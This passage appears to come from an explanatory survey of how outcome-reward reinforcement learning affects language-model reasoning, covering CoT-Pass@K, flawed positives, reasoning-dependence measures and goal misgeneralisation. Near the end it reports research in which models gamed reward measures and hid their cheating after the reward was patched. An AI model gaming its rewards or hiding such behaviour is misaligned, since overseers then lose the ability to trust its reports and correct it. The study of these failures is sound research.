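- Is the written reasoning valid? Each step should follow from what came before.
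- Does the answer depend on the reasoning? A model that has memorised 17 × 23 = 391 may write out a flawless long multiplication, but it would have given the same answer without it.
- Does the behaviour work in new cases? In the graph puzzles described earlier, one model learned to try only two branches, which worked on graphs with two branches but not on graphs with ten.

### Reasons that succeed equally often

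If two ways of reasoning succeed equally often in training, q₁ equals q₀ and the average update between them is zero. Something other than the reward for correctness then determines which one the model ends up using. This may be the starting policy, since the more common of two equally successful methods tends to take over, or a small extra reward that was not intended to favor either one.

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. Suppose a model can derive an answer step by step, or recall it and make up a short justification, and both methods always succeed. If the trainer adds a bonus of 0.01 for short responses, the best policy is to always recall the answer and make up the justification. Trainers can also use such tie-breakers on purpose, for example to favour a particular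 format.

Xu's theorem describes the best policy but not how long training takes to reach it. Under Williams's rule, a bonus of 0.01 would take about 1,330 time units to raise the favoured method's probability from 50 to 90 per cent, a hundred times as long as a reward difference of 1. GRPO can remove this delay on problems that the model has mastered. If all eight attempts in a group are right and four of them earn the bonus, the mean reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong.

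Xu also proves that an entropy bonus makes the sudden switch gradual. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the extra 0.01 would move the best policy only from an even split to about 52.5 per cent.

### Counting only sound solutions

A model can reach the right answer because two errors cancel, as in an example Wen and colleagues give from the 2024 AIME. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a given hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is one of the diagonals. The right answer is 480. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, which would have given 960 if the rest of its work had been correct. It also used half the diagonal, which is a corner's distance from the origin, as each of the corner's coordinates. This second error halved the result to 480,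 so a verifier that checks only the final answer would have rewarded it.

To exclude such cases, Wen and colleagues propose *CoT-Pass@K*. Unlike ordinary pass@K, it counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is correct as well as the answer. If a model makes G attempts and D of them have both a right answer and sound reasoning, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(G, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of G. Suppose that 8 of 64 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those are sound. Pass@8 is then 68 per cent and CoT-Pass@8 is 24 per cent.

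The difference matters most when K, the number of tries, is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer about 64 per cent of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 tries at each. Language models don't guess uniformly, but one right answer in a thousand tries can still be weak evidence of correct reasoning.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on final answers. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. But on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

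The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also soon reached sound solutions. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did not improve on the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

### When does the reasoning improve?

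Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and examined the model's attempts during training. Their run reached about 44 per cent on the 2024 AIME, below the 50 per cent the original developers reported. CoT-Pass@K on that test rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps, each with 16 gradient updates.

Among right answers to the training problems, the share with sound reasoning also rose from the start and kept rising. The averaging argument predicts this when sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. In the earlier invented example, this share would rise from 24 to 86 per cent by the time the model reasoned correctly in half its attempts.

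The improvement was slow, though. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning. On hard problems, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

### How reliable is the judge?

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in these results. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues plotted the results separately for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. The trained model scored well even when solutions had to pass all three checks. Wen and colleagues also read some of the hardest cases themselves.

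Repeating the check helps less than the paper's calculation implies. The calculated error rate falls exponentially with the number of checks, which requires the errors to be independent, but a judge that misses a subtle gap once will probably miss it again. Such errors probably didn't create the trained model's lead, though, because wrongly accepting flawed solutions would help whichever model writes more of them.

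A greater concern is that the judge may be biased towards full explanations. Under its instructions, it counts missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a valid but terse solution can fail the check. Models usually write longer solutions after this kind of training, so part of the gap may reflect how fully each model writes out its work.

### Did the base model already have these solutions?

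CoT-Pass@K was a reply to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

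Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but that it also loses some others. As further evidence, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were within the base model's normal range of output.

The researchers anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts.

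| Problems | Model | Solved problems checked | At least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| 2024 AIME | Base | 6 | 5 |
| 2024 AIME | Trained | 6 | 4 |

Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's successes on GSM8K. On AIME, the base model's six solved problems are too few to settle much. It solved a seventh, but Yue and colleagues left it out as ambiguous because the reasoning skipped steps. AIME is also where Wen and colleagues found the clearest gap. The coding results are harder to explain as luck, because a program has to pass every test. But the starting models in that comparison had already had other training before reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about raw base models.

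Other results are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains in pass@K for K up to 1,024, with a lasting gap on recent coding problems. They also cite *ProRL* (2025), which found new patterns of reasoning after longer training but some loss on pass@K. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims improvement beyond the base model, so researchers still disagree.

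Some of the loss at large K comes from the training method rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the F-GRPO experiments described earlier, plain GRPO lowered pass@256 in mathematics, but differential smoothing raised it above the base model's score.

The dispute also has limited bearing on whether a trained model reasons correctly. Suppose the base model writes a sound solution to a problem once in 500 attempts, and the trained model does so once in two. Yue and colleagues would say that training added no new ability, but the trained model still reasons correctly on that problem far more often.

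### Right answers with flawed reasoning

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked flawed reasoning directly during training. It calls an attempt a *flawed positive* if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. Before training, 20 to 40 per cent of three models' right answers were flawed positives, as judged by Qwen3-32B.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 per cent. Such answers therefore became more common among all attempts, and training reinforced some flawed reasoning along with sound reasoning. If accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6 to 18 per cent of all attempts.

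This seems to conflict with the rising share of sound reasoning that Wen and colleagues observed. The studies used different models and judges, but the mix of problems may also explain the conflict. Ding and colleagues found flawed positives most often on problems that a model rarely solves, and more of the right answers come from such problems as training progresses. Suppose all the right answers come from easy problems at first, and 30 per cent of those answers have flawed reasoning. Later the flawed share on easy problems falls to 15 per cent, but half of the right answers now come from hard problems, where the share is 45 per cent. The overall share is still 30 per cent, even though reasoning on easy problems has improved. Wen and colleagues separated easy problems from hard ones and averaged over problems, so this effect would show up less in their figures.

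### Do flawed attempts help at first?

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help the model learn early in training but hold it back later. To test this, they repeated the training but treated every flawed positive as a failure. The model improved more slowly at first on the 2024 AIME but ended up clearly better.

The averaging argument gives a reason to expect this. An outcome reward makes a shortcut that is right 30 per cent of the time more common when the model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, because the shortcut does better than average, but less common when the model succeeds in 60 per cent, because it then does worse. But the reward doesn't correct a flaw that doesn't lower the chance of success, such as skipping the justification for a step that happens to be true.

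The evidence that flawed attempts hurt later in training is stronger than the evidence that they help early on. The AIME score includes lucky answers, so a model that learns to guess well will score higher at first even if it learns nothing about sound reasoning from the guesses.

Ding and colleagues propose FAPO, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO then compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, as in these two invented groups of 16.

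| Stage | Sound | Flawed but right | Wrong | Average reward | Flawed attempt minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 4 | 10 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Later | 8 | 4 | 4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

FAPO training reinforces flawed positives, which are attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, while wrong answers outnumber sound attempts. It discourages them afterwards, and the switch is automatic. To detect flawed positives, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on labels from Qwen3-32B. With FAPO, the share of flawed positives fell, and scores rose on the AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. Training took less than 20 per cent longer.

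Measuring the share of flaws with Qwen3-32B is somewhat circular, because that model also supplied the labels. Ding and colleagues therefore checked some attempts by hand, and the results agreed with the model's judgments. The measured share also depends on the judge's standards. Several smaller models they tried as judges flagged many sound solutions, sometimes only because a fraction was left unsimplified.

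Ding and colleagues tried a more detailed reward, the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only steps that were very likely to be right and to skip the rest. Its solutions then jumped to conclusions, and progress stalled.

### Accuracy and reasoning quality

Liu and colleagues also measured reasoning quality in *SCOPE-RL*, discussed earlier for its sub-questions for hard problems. Language models labelled each step of a solution as useful or as one of four less useful kinds, including errors. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Instruct trained on problems from one of the two collections.

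| Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Position of first error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 54.8% | 0.665 | 5,727 |
| GRPO on final answers | 55.8% | 56.8% | 0.606 | 6,936 |
| GRPO with sub-questions | 65.9% | 60.7% | 0.638 | 6,948 |
| Sub-questions, then step quality | 66.4% | 64.5% | 0.703 | 5,815 |

The position of the first error runs from 0 at the beginning of a solution to 1 at the end. GRPO on final answers raised accuracy by 15 points but the share of useful steps by only 2, and the first error came earlier relative to the solution's length. This may not be a real decline, since the solutions became about a fifth longer. If steps kept the same length, the first error came after slightly more steps than before. With the other collection, GRPO raised the share of useful steps by 5 points, and the first error stayed at about the same relative position.

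The last row shows the results after Liu and colleagues added a second stage of training, which rewarded right answers according to their share of useful steps, with deductions for errors, repetition and length. Wrong answers received no reward, so the model couldn't gain by writing tidy but mistaken solutions. This stage improved the reasoning measures and cut the length by 16 per cent, but accuracy barely changed. Reasoning can therefore get better or worse without much effect on the number of right answers, which is why rewarding right answers alone has so little effect on it.

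### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A judge can't tell from reading a valid solution whether the model needed it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. If the answer is just as likely after the first few words as after the full text, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on it.

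Their measure, the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), is

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the full reasoning makes the answer 95 per cent likely. CIR is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms) if the answer is already 90 per cent likely at every earlier point, and about 0.43 if it stays at 10 per cent until the end.

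The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether the reasoning contains enough information to reach an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. SR doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, so a correct solution could score 0 if it says "now reverse each row" without copying out the matrix, because a reader without the question has no rows to reverse.

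They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for final answers only. CIR fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Tasks where the reasoning was useful before training tended to be those where it was useful afterwards.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 points better. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need its reasoning on tasks with low scores, since it comes from separate training runs and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

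Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 per cent of the tasks with smaller improvements. For example, the model got better at a puzzle about transforming matrices while its written reasoning shrank to a vague restatement of the instructions. But in a geometry task, it learned to write out slopes and line equations, and its answers depended on them.

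### Two remedies

The first remedy is to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and collected explanations from o3-mini, a stronger model. They trained the small model to imitate the explanations but not the final answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the usual outcome reward. These are approximate scores at the end of training.

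| Explanations used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent without explanations to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. A handful of examples changed the reasoning considerably, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the change. This suggests that the model could produce useful reasoning on these tasks, but did so too rarely at the start for outcome rewards to reinforce it.

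The other remedy needs no expert explanations. Yu and colleagues added either the CIR or the SR of each attempt to its reward. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. On tasks that the model could hardly do, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, since it contains no information about the right answer.

A model could game both extra rewards. It could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. In principle, it could also raise its CIR by answering worse when cut off early. With the weights they recommend, a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. This did no visible harm here, but Liu and colleagues avoid the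 risk by giving wrong answers no reward.

Xu describes a more serious failure in earlier experiments, in which models that had learned to cheat under a weak reward learned to hide the cheating when researchers patched the reward. Judging the reasoning during training may therefore make the text look better without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

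Wen and colleagues found that outcome rewards improved reasoning, while Yu and colleagues found that they often made the answer depend less on it. Whether reasoning is valid and whether it affects the answer are different questions. A solution can be valid without affecting the answer, and the answer can depend heavily on an invalid solution, as with the rhombus.

The tasks also differed in a way that should matter if the averaging argument is right. AIME problems are hard to answer without working through them, so attempts with sound reasoning succeed much more often and q₁ − q₀ is large. Yu and colleagues chose puzzles that their model could already partly solve. When the model can answer a puzzle directly, attempts succeed about equally often whether or not their reasoning is sound, so q₁ − q₀ is close to zero and outcome rewards do nothing to keep the reasoning useful. This explanation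 also fits the results on tasks with very large gains in accuracy, where success presumably depended on reasoning.

Model size may matter too. Wen and colleagues studied DAPO-Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, while Yu and colleagues mainly studied a model with 3 billion. Neither group ran the other's tests, so we don't know how much DAPO-Qwen-32B's answers depend on its sound-looking solutions.

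### New cases

A learner can succeed throughout training for the wrong reason. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for which Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere for testing, the program still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the program kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

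Going for the coin and running to the right had earned exactly the same reward in training, so no number of attempts could have distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much rarer when a small share of the training levels had coins in random places. A small share can be enough because, by the counting formula, about 400 attempts will reveal the difference if running to the right fails in 2 per cent of levels and going for the coin always works.

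Language models trained on final answers have generalised well in some cases and badly in others. DAPO-Qwen-32B reasoned better on the 2025 AIME, whose problems it can't have seen, but not on the physics problems in Minerva. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with existing methods often fail when they meet a rephrased question, a distracting detail or a harder version. One example is a model that sees the word "average" and mechanically applies a fixed formula.

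Wang and colleagues blame the reward. They collected solutions to mathematics and coding problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had people check the steps with the help of software. Even the two process reward models they tested scored lucky guesses about as highly as sound solutions, and scored sound reasoning with a mistake at the end almost as low as complete failures. Replacing the outcome reward with such a model would not solve the problem. The experiment shows which solutions the rewards favour, but not that the rewards caused the failures on new questions.

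Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward a step if small disturbances to the network's internal representation of it leave the predicted answer unchanged. They report better generalisation on a range of benchmarks. However, a step with no influence on the answer passes this test perfectly. They add a second term to exclude uninformative steps, but it measures how well the representation survives the disturbance, not whether the answer depends on that representation.

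Training on cases where the wrong reason fails, the remedy from CoinRun, works only if the model sometimes succeeds on those cases. The graph-puzzle model that tried only two branches also had hard graphs in its training set, but it never solved one, so it kept the shortcut.
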